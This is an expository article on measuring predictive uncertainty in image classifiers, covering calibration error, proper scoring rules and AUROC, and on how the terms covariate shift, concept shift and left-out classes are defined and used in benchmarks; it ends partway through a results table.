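# Covariate shift, concept shift and left-out classes as tests of predictive uncertainty

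## How predictive uncertainty is measured, and why it is tested on changed data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and most classifiers give each class a probability. Predictive uncertainty is an estimate of how likely a prediction is to be wrong, based on those probabilities or on another number computed from the model. The estimate matters when people act on predictions. For example, a doctor can look again at a scan that a model classified with little confidence. Researchers check these estimates on ordinary test data and on data that differ from the training data. The changed data may show objects on the classifier's list altered by fog, blur or sensor noise, or they may show something that is not on the list.

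### A classifier with ten classes

Take a neural network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. For each photograph its last layer produces ten numbers, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

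Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Their exponentials are about 54.6 for cat, 20.1 for dog and 1 for each of the others, which add up to 82.7. Dividing each exponential by this total gives cat a probability of 66%, dog 24% and every other class a little over 1%. The network therefore predicts "cat" with a confidence of 66%. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability.

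Entropy depends on all ten probabilities: $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ when the ten classes share it equally. The prediction for the cat photograph has an entropy of 1.04. If all the remaining 34% went to dog, the confidence would still be 66%, but the entropy would drop to 0.64 because only two classes would have any probability.

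A softmax classifier with ten classes gives a photograph of a camel ten probabilities that add up to one, even if none of the classes is "camel", because it has no output for "none of these". Softmax also exponentiates the logits, which turns modest differences between them into large differences between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They also found that misclassified inputs and inputs unlike the training data tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified ones. So confidence can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is far from the actual probability of being correct.

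### Calibration and proper scores

Calibration concerns the face value. A classifier is calibrated if, among all its predictions at 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, this reads $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for all $p$. A finite test set holds too few predictions at any exact confidence to check the equation directly. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by sorting $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

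$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here are twenty invented predictions in three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 5 | 55% | 3 | 60% | 5 |
| 60–80% | 5 | 72% | 3 | 60% | 12 |
| 80–100% | 10 | 95% | 8 | 80% | 15 |

The ECE is ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 12 + ½ × 15, or 11.75 percentage points. This result depends on the choice of bins. Merging the two lower bins reduces the ECE to 9.25 points, because the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin then cancels part of the overconfidence in the next. Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on a dataset of 100 classes, against 4.9% for a five-layer network of a much older design. The larger network was more accurate.

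A model can have a low ECE without making informative forecasts. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can achieve perfect calibration by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. With ten equally common classes, such a model would give each class a probability of 10%, be right 10% of the time and have an ECE of zero.

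Proper scoring rules penalise such a forecast. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasting the outcome's true distribution gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast matches that score. Forecasters in meteorology, economics and psychology had such rules by the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

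Squared error shows why the property holds. Let an event have true probability $q$ and let the forecast be $p$. The expected squared error is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, its derivative is $2(p-q)$, and the minimum is at $p = q$. The expected absolute error is $q + p(1-2q)$, a straight line in $p$, so the best forecast is 0 or 1 unless $q = 1/2$, when all forecasts do equally well. Training on absolute error would therefore encourage overconfidence.

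Two strictly proper scoring rules are common in this field. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and papers usually report it with the sign reversed, as negative log-likelihood. The Brier score is the squared error summed over all classes, $\sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Lower values of the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are better. If the example photograph shows a cat, the negative log-likelihood is 0.42 and the Brier score 0.18. If it shows a dog, they are 1.42 and 1.01; if it shows a ship, 4.42 and 1.47. The log-likelihood heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to the correct class, and Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on tail probabilities as a drawback. The model that gives every class a probability of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.90 on every input.

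The Brier score also equals reliability (the calibration error) plus the inherent uncertainty of the labels, minus resolution, which is how much the forecasts differ from the overall class frequencies. The uniform forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution.

The scale of the score can differ between papers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) divides the sum by the number of classes. Ovadia and colleagues include the same division in their formula, but their tables for a ten-class problem contain values as high as 0.747. Those values are evidently undivided sums, since no score could exceed 0.2 after the division.

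### Ranking and flagging

Often the user only wants to know which inputs to set aside. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random input that should be flagged gets a higher uncertainty score than a random one that should not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three photographs of known classes get confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three of unknown classes get 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. In eight of the nine possible pairs, the unknown photograph has the lower confidence, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving all six confidences would not change it, but could make the calibration much worse.

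A working system also needs a threshold. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of foreign inputs that pass as known when the threshold is set so that 95% of known inputs pass. It can change much more than the AUROC does. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a network trained on ten classes against images from another collection. Their method, ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs each image, lowered the FPR@95 from 34.7% with plain confidence to 4.3%, while the AUROC rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%.

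"Positive" here means "known", though a reader who thinks of a detector as an alarm may expect the opposite. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same convention. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged. The same swap turns FPR@95 into a different measurement, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of the foreign inputs and counts the false alarms among known ones.

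These measures also differ in what the tester has to know. The tester can compute confidence and entropy from the output alone. Accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and log-likelihood also require the correct class of every input, and that class must be one the classifier can predict. For example, the log-likelihood of a camel photograph is undefined for a network without a camel output. AUROC and FPR@95 require only a division of the inputs into two groups. The tester needs the correct classes to separate right from wrong predictions, but only needs to know which collection each input came from to separate known from foreign inputs.

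### Sources of uncertainty and ways to estimate it

Researchers often divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a photograph so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, and more data can reduce it. A single softmax output does not show which kind lowered the model's confidence.

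Plain confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the simplest estimate. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend, divides all logits by one positive number $T$, chosen to maximise the likelihood of held-out labelled data. With $T = 2$, the model's confidence on the cat photograph falls from 66% to 37%. The prediction is still "cat" because the division keeps the logits in the same order, so accuracy cannot change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results with and without this step, since general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between models.

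A deep ensemble (Lakshminarayanan and colleagues) averages the probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Feature-distance scores instead use a network's internal representation. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the average representation of each class and score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average, which takes the spread of the training data into account. They argue that softmax confidence can be high for any input far from the boundary between classes, including one that is also far from all the training data.

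### Why ordinary test data are not enough

Calibration is defined for a particular distribution of inputs and labels. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that their training, validation and test sets all come from the same distribution. A temperature chosen on clear photographs makes confidence match accuracy on clear photographs, but not necessarily on foggy ones. A network might classify 1,000 clear photographs with 90% confidence and get 900 right, then classify 1,000 foggy ones with the same confidence and get only 600 right. Tests on clear photographs would not reveal this overconfidence.

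Ovadia and colleagues accept that enough labelled examples from the new conditions would make it possible to measure the gap and correct it, but they note that the data reaching a deployed system may change with the time of day, the season or popular trends. They suggest that evaluating predictive uncertainty is most meaningful under such changes, partly because a correction fitted on held-out data works well on similar data but can fail after a mild change. This seems right as an argument about what a test can distinguish, because if fitting one number brings most models close to calibration on familiar data, a good result there is weak evidence about any other data.

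The benchmark has two test conditions. In one, the tester alters the ordinary test inputs, for instance by adding noise or rotating an image, and the true label is still one of the classifier's classes. In the benchmark, this is called covariate shift, though the term's formal definition is stricter. Accuracy is expected to fall, and a good model's confidence should fall with it. Because every input still has a correct label, the tester can compute ECE, the Brier score and log-likelihood at each level of alteration.

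The other condition uses a completely different dataset, whose inputs belong to none of the classes. No correct label is available, so Ovadia and colleagues look at the distribution of confidence and entropy and check whether uncertainty is higher than on known inputs. If a tester counted every prediction on such inputs as an error, accuracy would be zero by definition and ECE would equal the average confidence. This partly explains why, as Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) note in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, calibration studies concentrate on changes of style and detection studies on changes of meaning.

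A few image collections supply most of the material for both conditions:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images (32 × 32 pixels) in the ten classes of the example above, 10,000 of them for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format and a similar style, but in 100 classes that do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from Google Street View pictures, also at 32 × 32 pixels.
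- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images and the CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, generated them with 15 main types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity, and each image keeps the label of its original.

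Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five severities each, producing 80 altered versions of the test set. They also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, where none of the labels the networks can predict is correct.

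## Kinds of dataset shift, and where a new class fits

Researchers usually call a test with altered images covariate shift, and some call a test with new classes concept shift. Both terms are older than the benchmarks that use them. Their formal definitions depend on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs, and do not mention classes missing from the training data. As a result, different authors can classify the same test as covariate shift, prior probability shift or concept shift.

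### The 2012 taxonomy

By 2012, researchers had many names for a difference between training and test data, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also disagreed about individual terms. Several definitions of covariate shift required the relation from input to label to stay the same, but one required it to change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, compared these definitions and proposed a common set. Their general term is dataset shift, which covers any difference between the joint distributions of inputs $x$ and classes $y$ in training and testing:

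$$P_{tr}(y, x) \neq P_{tst}(y, x)$$

A joint distribution can be written as $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ or as $P(x \mid y)P(y)$. Both are correct for any data, so Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between them by the direction of causation. In an X→Y problem the input determines the label, as in their example of credit card fraud, where the cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem the label determines the input, as when a disease produces symptoms.

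Amos Storkey had argued for this causal approach in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Suppose a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, $P(x)$, but not the risk for a person with given habits, $P(y \mid x)$. Spam works the other way round, because the proportion of spam, $P(y)$, can rise while spam messages keep their typical vocabulary, $P(x \mid y)$. In both cases an outside event changes one causal factor but not the other.

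The taxonomy has three named kinds of shift:

| Kind of shift | X→Y problems | Y→X problems |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{tst}(y \mid x)$, $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{tst}(x)$ | not defined |
| Prior probability shift | not defined | $P_{tr}(x \mid y) = P_{tst}(x \mid y)$, $P_{tr}(y) \neq P_{tst}(y)$ |
| Concept shift | $P_{tr}(y \mid x) \neq P_{tst}(y \mid x)$, $P_{tr}(x) = P_{tst}(x)$ | $P_{tr}(x \mid y) \neq P_{tst}(x \mid y)$, $P_{tr}(y) = P_{tst}(y)$ |
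| No name | both factors change | both factors change |

The closing summary of the 2012 paper lists $P(y \mid x)$ as the unchanged factor in prior probability shift, which must be a slip. If $P(y \mid x)$ stayed the same while $P(y)$ changed, $P(x)$ would have to change too, and the formulas would be those of covariate shift.

### Worked examples

The paper illustrates each kind of shift with one input variable $x_0$ and two classes, 0 and 1. For covariate shift, the training inputs form two bell curves with variance 0.5, centred at −2 and 2, and the labels follow the rule

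$$P(y = 1 \mid x_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_0/0.2}}$$

Class 1 therefore has a probability of 0.7% at −1, 50% at 0 and 99.3% at 1. In the test data the centres of the two curves move to −1 and 1, but the rule stays the same. The share of inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, where the label is least certain, rises from about 2% to 22%. A model that has learned the rule exactly becomes less accurate on average, but also less confident, so it stays calibrated.

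Storkey concludes that a true model of $P(y \mid x)$ needs no adjustment under covariate shift. Adjustment can help, however, when a model is too simple to represent the true rule. For example, if the data follow a curve, a straight line fitted only to the range of the test inputs can predict much better there than one fitted to the whole training range. Some methods therefore give more weight to training examples from regions where test inputs are common.

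A second example in the 2012 paper is meant to show covariate shift harming a classifier, but it does not meet the paper's own definition. The two classes start as bell curves centered at −1.5 and 1.5, and in the test data the second curve moves to 0.5. Moreno-Torres and colleagues state that $P(y \mid x_0)$ does not change, yet they show the best boundary between the classes moving, and that boundary depends only on $P(y \mid x_0)$. If the classes are equally common, moving the curve raises the probability of class 1 at $x_0 = 0$ from 50% to 88%. The move changes the distribution of inputs within a class but not the class frequencies, which the taxonomy calls concept shift in a Y→X problem.

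For prior probability shift, the classes are bell curves centered at −2 and 2, and the share of class 1 rises from 50% to 70%. These curves barely overlap, so the change has little effect on predictions. In a second version, the curves are centered at −1.5 and 1.5, and the share of class 1 rises to 80%. The best boundary then moves from 0 to about −0.23, because an ambiguous input is now more likely to belong to the more common class.

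If the new class frequencies are known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. If they are not, the test inputs contain evidence about them. Storkey points out, for example, that a mailbox in which most messages contain typical spam words is unlikely to be free of spam. But this inference only works if the shift is prior probability shift. Suppose half of the training messages are spam, and the word "prize" appears in 80% of spam and 20% of other mail. A message with the word then has an 80% chance of being spam. In the test data, 68% of messages contain the word. Under covariate shift, the chance that a message with the word is spam would still be 80%. Under prior probability shift, the share of spam must have risen to 80%, which raises that chance to 94%.

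The unlabelled messages fit both explanations equally well. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, notes more generally that test inputs alone cannot show which of the two shifts has occurred, although assuming one or the other tends to give conspicuously different estimates. Like Storkey, he recommends choosing between them on causal grounds.

The paper's example of concept shift keeps the inputs at −2 and 2 and changes the rule to

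$$P_{tst}(y = 1 \mid x_0) = \frac{1}{\left(1 + e^{-(2 + x_0)/0.2}\right)\left(1 + e^{-(2 - x_0)/0.2}\right)}$$

This probability is close to 1 between −2 and 2 and close to 0 outside that range. An input at −1, which almost certainly belonged to class 0 in training, now almost certainly belongs to class 1. For an input at 3, the most likely class changes from 1 to 0.

When both factors change, Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider the problem "impossible to solve" for the time being, though they think such cases are rarer than the others. Later work has looked for restricted versions that might be solvable. In factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues proposed in 2021, the ratio between the test and training distributions is a function of the input multiplied by a function of the label. Covariate shift and prior probability shift are special cases. Tasche shows that even this restricted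 shift is not fully identifiable without labels from the test data or further assumptions.

### Strict concept shift leaves every score unchanged

A classifier that learned the first rule in the concept shift example still assigns positive inputs to class 1 and negative inputs to class 0 when the second rule applies. It is wrong about inputs between −2 and 0 and inputs above 2, which make up about half the data. Its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 50%, but its confidence does not change.

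The same failure affects every uncertainty score that depends only on the input and the training data, including softmax confidence, entropy, ensemble averages and Mahalanobis distance. Under strict concept shift, the relation from input to label changes but the input distribution does not, so $P_{tr}(x) = P_{tst}(x)$. A trained model's score $s(x)$ therefore has the same distribution whether $x$ is drawn from the original or the test distribution.

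Counting ties as half, the AUROC for separating changed from unchanged data is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s(x') > s(x)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s(x') = s(x))$$

Since the two scores are independent and have the same distribution, $s(x')$ is equally likely to be larger or smaller than $s(x)$. These two probabilities and the probability of a tie add to one, so the AUROC is 0.5. Collecting more inputs does not help, because a batch of a thousand test inputs has the same distribution as a batch of a thousand original ones.

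Researchers who study data streams have reached the same conclusion about detection. They call a change in $P(y \mid x)$ real drift and a change in $P(x)$ virtual drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits Žliobaitė with observing in 2010 that nobody can detect a change in $P(y \mid x)$ without labels if $P(x)$ stays fixed. It adds that a system that monitors the data continuously may be able to follow the change if $P(x)$ shifts at intermediate stages, even if the first and last input distributions are identical.

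When $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ change together, a detector can respond to the change in inputs, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts this case as detectable. An alarm would still not show whether $P(y \mid x)$ had changed, since the inputs could change in the same way without it.

The direct remedy is to collect labels from the new conditions. Storkey argues that failing to check a model in its actual environment when possible would be negligent, and that even a few labelled test cases provide a lot of information. He makes an exception for single predictions, such as an election forecast, where the true answer arrives too late to help.

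The proof does not cover concept shift in Y→X problems. If a disease begins to cause different symptoms but stays just as common, $P(x \mid y)$ changes and $P(y)$ does not. The mix of symptoms among patients will usually change too, and a score could detect that change.

### How "concept shift" came to include new classes

A benchmark of strict concept shift would be useless for comparing scores, since every score would get an AUROC of 0.5. Tian and colleagues use a different definition in their tests of detection under what they call concept shift. They start from the 2012 formulas for X→Y problems, observe that $P(y \mid x)$ rarely changes in images without some change in $P(x)$, and replace $P_{tr}(x) = P_{tst}(x)$ with $P_{tr}(x) \approx P_{tst}(x)$. They take the approximation to mean that low-level image statistics may stay the same. Under this definition, CIFAR-100 counts as concept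 shift for a network trained on CIFAR-10, because its classes are different but its style is similar.

This is a large change to the definition. Photographs of camels and cats may share a resolution, a range of colours and similar backgrounds, but people can easily tell them apart. As distributions over whole images, the two groups barely overlap, so $P(x)$ has changed almost completely, which is what allows a detector to work. The comparison of $P(y \mid x)$ is also unclear, because training data without anything like a camel do not determine how likely each label is for a photograph of one.

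Other papers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts covariate shift with "semantic (label) shift", in which the label space can differ and the model should not make a prediction. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A driving system that was not trained on bicycles needs to detect semantic shift when one appears. At night, the same system may see only familiar classes but could still perform worse, so it also needs to detect covariate shift.

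The formula in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* is broader than this description. It defines semantic shift as a difference between the distributions of categories in training and testing. Taken literally, this definition would include a test set with the same categories as the training set but twice the proportion of trucks.

Surveys published in 2025 still use the terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats "concept shift" and "semantic shift" as the same thing, and gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats that then sees a fox. In its formula, $P(y \mid x)$ must change and $P(x)$ may or may not change, so it also includes X→Y cases that Moreno-Torres and colleagues left unnamed and considered impossible to solve.

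The fox would count as label shift in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025). They define label shift as a change in $P(y)$ with $P(x \mid y)$ unchanged, and their example is a third class appearing in a two-class problem. They reserve concept shift for its strict sense, in which a label's definition changes as new knowledge becomes available, and group both under semantic shift.

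*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) also defines semantic shift as a change in $P(y)$, which often introduces new categories or alters existing ones. But *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) limits semantic shift to new classes and uses "label shift" for changes caused by reweighting classes, later editing or mislabelling.

"Concept shift" has yet another meaning in the literature on data streams. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors use it for any abrupt change and "concept drift" for a continuous one. The term then describes the speed of the change, regardless of which part of the distribution changes. A reader who sees "concept shift" in a paper therefore has to check how the test data were built. "Semantic shift" is a less ambiguous name for new classes, although it can also include changes in the frequency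 or definition of known ones.

### Where a left-out class belongs

Suppose a tester removes every deer image from the CIFAR-10 training data, trains a network on the other nine classes and tests it on all ten. The 2012 paper does not cover this kind of test, so placing it in the taxonomy requires applying the paper's definitions.

If the label causes the image, this is prior probability shift. The share of deer rises from zero in training to 10% in testing, and the share of each other class falls from 11.1% to 10%. The distribution of photographs within each known class, such as cats, stays the same.

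The 2012 account of sample selection by Moreno-Torres and colleagues supports this reading. They define a kind of selection that depends only on an example's class, and they note that it can produce prior probability shift. Removing all deer is an extreme case, where the probability of keeping an image is 0 for deer and 1 for everything else.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study this situation formally. Their motivating example is a diagnostic system when a new disease such as COVID-19 arrives. With $k$ known classes, they assume that

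$$p_s(x \mid y = j) = p_t(x \mid y = j) \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, k, \qquad p_s(y = k+1) = 0$$

where $s$ stands for the source (training) data and $t$ for the target (test) data. The frequencies of the known classes may also change. The task is to estimate how common each class is in the target data, including the new one, and to train a classifier for all $k + 1$ classes. The learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

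Whether this is possible depends on how much the new class resembles the old ones. Imagine two known diseases, A and B, and three possible symptoms. Half of all A patients have the first symptom, a quarter of all B patients have the second, and everyone else has only the third. If 20% of the patients in a new hospital have the first symptom and 10% have the second, then 40% must have disease A and 40% must have disease B. The remaining 20% must have the new disease, although nobody has diagnosed a case of it. The calculation would fail if the new disease could also cause the first two symptoms, because some of the patients counted as A or B might have the new disease.

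Garg and colleagues call the favourable condition strong positivity and prove that it is sufficient. It requires each known class to have some inputs that neither the new class nor any other known class produces. Another sufficient condition, separability, requires that the new class not overlap with the known classes and that the known classes be distinguishable from one another by their distributions. The paper's practical method, PULSE, first estimates the new frequencies of the known classes and resamples the training data to match. It then looks for the part of the target data that the resampled classes do not account for. In experiments on seven datasets of images, text, and biological and medical data, PULSE improved target accuracy by 10–25% over earlier methods for new classes.

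*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) uses the same set-up and connects it to ecology, where researchers may have confirmed sightings of a species and an unlabelled sample of places where it may or may not live. Absence is then the class with no labelled examples.

These results do not provide a score for a single photograph. As Garg and colleagues point out, out-of-distribution detection has no access to unlabelled data containing the new class. The guarantees also require the known classes to keep the same appearance. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) allows the known classes to change in other ways while a new one appears, and shows that the conditions from the label shift setting then no longer guarantee a unique answer. A test that adds both fog and deer is a case of this harder problem if the fog also appears in photographs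 of the known classes.

If the image causes the label, the deer test looks like covariate shift. An annotator with a list of all ten classes would label every photograph by the same fixed rule, while the test inputs extend into a region with no training examples. This reading requires the rule to cover the missing class too, and it is exact only if the classes do not overlap.

To see why, take an unclear photograph that the annotator would label "dog" 60% of the time and "deer" 40% of the time. Among the training data that remain after the tester removes everything labelled "deer", photographs like this one are always labelled "dog". For a known class $k$, the removal changes the probability to

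$$P_{tr}(y = k \mid x) = \frac{P(y = k \mid x)}{1 - P(y = \text{deer} \mid x)}$$

The probability of "dog" is 100% in training and 60% in testing, so both the inputs and the relation from input to label have changed. Prior probability shift avoids this difficulty because the images within each known class keep the same distribution, however much the classes overlap. It is therefore the more exact description when a tester removes a class by its label. A new class in a deployed system is less certain to fit this description, because nobody has ensured that the known classes stay the same.

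The deer test counts as concept shift only under a relaxed definition, such as that of Tian and colleagues. Strict concept shift requires the inputs to stay the same, and the Y→X version requires the class frequencies to stay the same, but both change in the deer test.

### The same names for opposite tests

The corrupted photographs in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are the standard example of covariate shift in image benchmarks. They keep their labels, so the class frequencies $P(y)$ stay the same, but $P(x \mid y)$ changes. If labels cause images, this is concept shift by the 2012 definition. Neither Moreno-Torres and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues draw this conclusion, but it follows from the formulas.

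| Test | If labels cause images | If images cause labels | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, same class frequencies | concept shift | covariate shift, if the labelling rule still holds | covariate shift |
| Class left out of training | prior probability shift from zero | covariate shift, if the classes do not overlap | concept shift |
| Same images, new labelling rule | concept shift, if class frequencies stay the same | strict concept shift | concept shift |

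Corrupted images also fit what Storkey's chapter calls domain shift, in which an unobserved quantity $x_0$ keeps its relation to the label, but the way it turns into the observed input changes. His examples include changes in lighting and in camera calibration. For a blurred photograph, $x_0$ would be the undamaged scene. The later taxonomy does not keep domain shift as a separate kind.

One could object that people label photographs by looking at them, which would make the label an effect of the image. Image classification would then be an X→Y problem, and covariate shift would be the right name for what happens when images are corrupted.

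*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes three views of the causal relation between images of handwritten digits and their labels. In the first, the writer thinks of a digit and then produces the image, so the label causes the image. In the second, the image causes the label. In the third, hidden variables affect both. Supporters of the first view point out that adding unlabelled images to the training data often improves a classifier. If labels were only an effect of images, knowing more about which images exist should reveal little about the rule for labelling them.

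The history of ImageNet does not settle the matter either. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that annotators in the original procedure validated a single proposed label for each image and did not choose freely among all the classes. The proposed label came before the annotator's judgement, but the judgement depended on the image, so neither causal direction, from image to label or from label to image, describes the process on its own.

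The objection has a further weakness for corrupted copies, because the annotators looked at the originals. Blur can turn a photograph of a cat into an image that would usually be labelled "dog" in the clean collection, but the copy keeps the label "cat", so the relation from observed image to label has changed. This should be rare with light fog, where "covariate shift" is a reasonable approximation if annotators assign labels by looking at the images, but the approximation gets worse with severe blur.

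### The taxonomy assumes shared classes and overlapping data

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define a classification problem by one set of $N$ classes and compare two distributions over it. A new class such as "deer" fits this definition if it is added to the set in advance with a training probability of zero, which is how Garg and colleagues treat their new class. The definitions of dataset shift then still apply, but the usual methods of correcting for it do not.

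The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by $P_{tst}(x)/P_{tr}(x)$, so that inputs more common in testing than in training count for more. An image with no counterpart in the training data would need an infinite weight, and there is no training example to apply it to. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a similar problem in credit scoring, which they call censorship. If a bank's fixed rule rejects every applicant of a certain kind, the bank never learns how many would have repaid.

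The correction for prior probability shift multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results. The old frequency of deer is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Knowing that 10% of the test images show deer would not help by itself, because the nine-class training data contain no information about what deer look like.

Tasche explicitly requires that every class have a positive probability in both the training and test data, and that every event possible in the test data also be possible in the training data. Garg and colleagues note that most theory on covariate shift and label shift assumes a similar overlap, but that many benchmarks violate this assumption.

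For sample selection bias, Moreno-Torres and colleagues require the reverse, that every input possible in training also be possible in testing. The deer test meets this condition because all nine known classes appear in the test set, but it fails Tasche's because the label "deer" appears only there.

Corrupted images may satisfy both. Tasche points out that "possible" can mean a very small probability, and a large enough collection of ordinary photographs would include some taken in fog. Collecting more data could therefore make up for a lack of foggy photographs, but not for a lack of deer as long as the tester removes every deer from the training set.

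## Changed inputs with known classes

A tester can measure how far accuracy falls on foggy photographs of known classes and check whether confidence falls by the same amount. Kim and Kwon (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* that every prediction on new classes is wrong, so lower confidence is always better. Confidence on known classes can be too low as well as too high.

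### When accuracy falls from 95% to 70%

Suppose three networks each sort photographs into ten classes. Each gets 95% of clear photographs right and is 95% confident about every one. In fog, the accuracy of all three falls to 70%. Network A's confidence also falls to 70% on every photograph, while network B's stays at 95%. Network C is 90% confident about 60% of the foggy photographs and gets 90% of those right. It is 40% confident about the others and gets 40% of those right. In the table, each network divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes.

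| Network and condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, clear | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| A, fog | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| B, fog | 70% | 95% | 25 | 0.57 | 1.59 |
| C, fog | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.43 | 1.12 |

Suppose a user accepts every prediction with at least 90% confidence. Out of 1,000 foggy photographs, the user would accept all of B's predictions, including 300 errors, but only 600 of C's, including 60 errors, and none of A's. A and C both have an ECE of zero, but only C's confidence shows which photographs are difficult. C therefore gets a better Brier score and log-likelihood than A, which is why testers report these measures alongside ECE.

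### The 2019 image experiments

Ovadia and colleagues trained residual networks, a common type of image classifier, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 layers for ImageNet. They tested these networks on the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They compared plain confidence, temperature scaling fitted on clean images and deep ensembles of ten networks with several other methods:

- Dropout switches off a random part of the network for each of 128 predictions and averages the results.
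- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a probability distribution over weights instead of single values, draws 128 sets of weights and averages the predictions.
- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI restrict these procedures to the final layer.

The appendix gives quartiles over all corrupted versions of each test set. For example, plain confidence on CIFAR-10 has a 75th percentile of 28.8, so its ECE was above 28.8 points on about a quarter of the corrupted versions. Each cell below lists the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, with ECE in percentage points.

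| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | Brier score, CIFAR-10 | Brier score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 | 0.243 / 0.425 / 0.747 | 0.553 / 0.733 / 0.914 |
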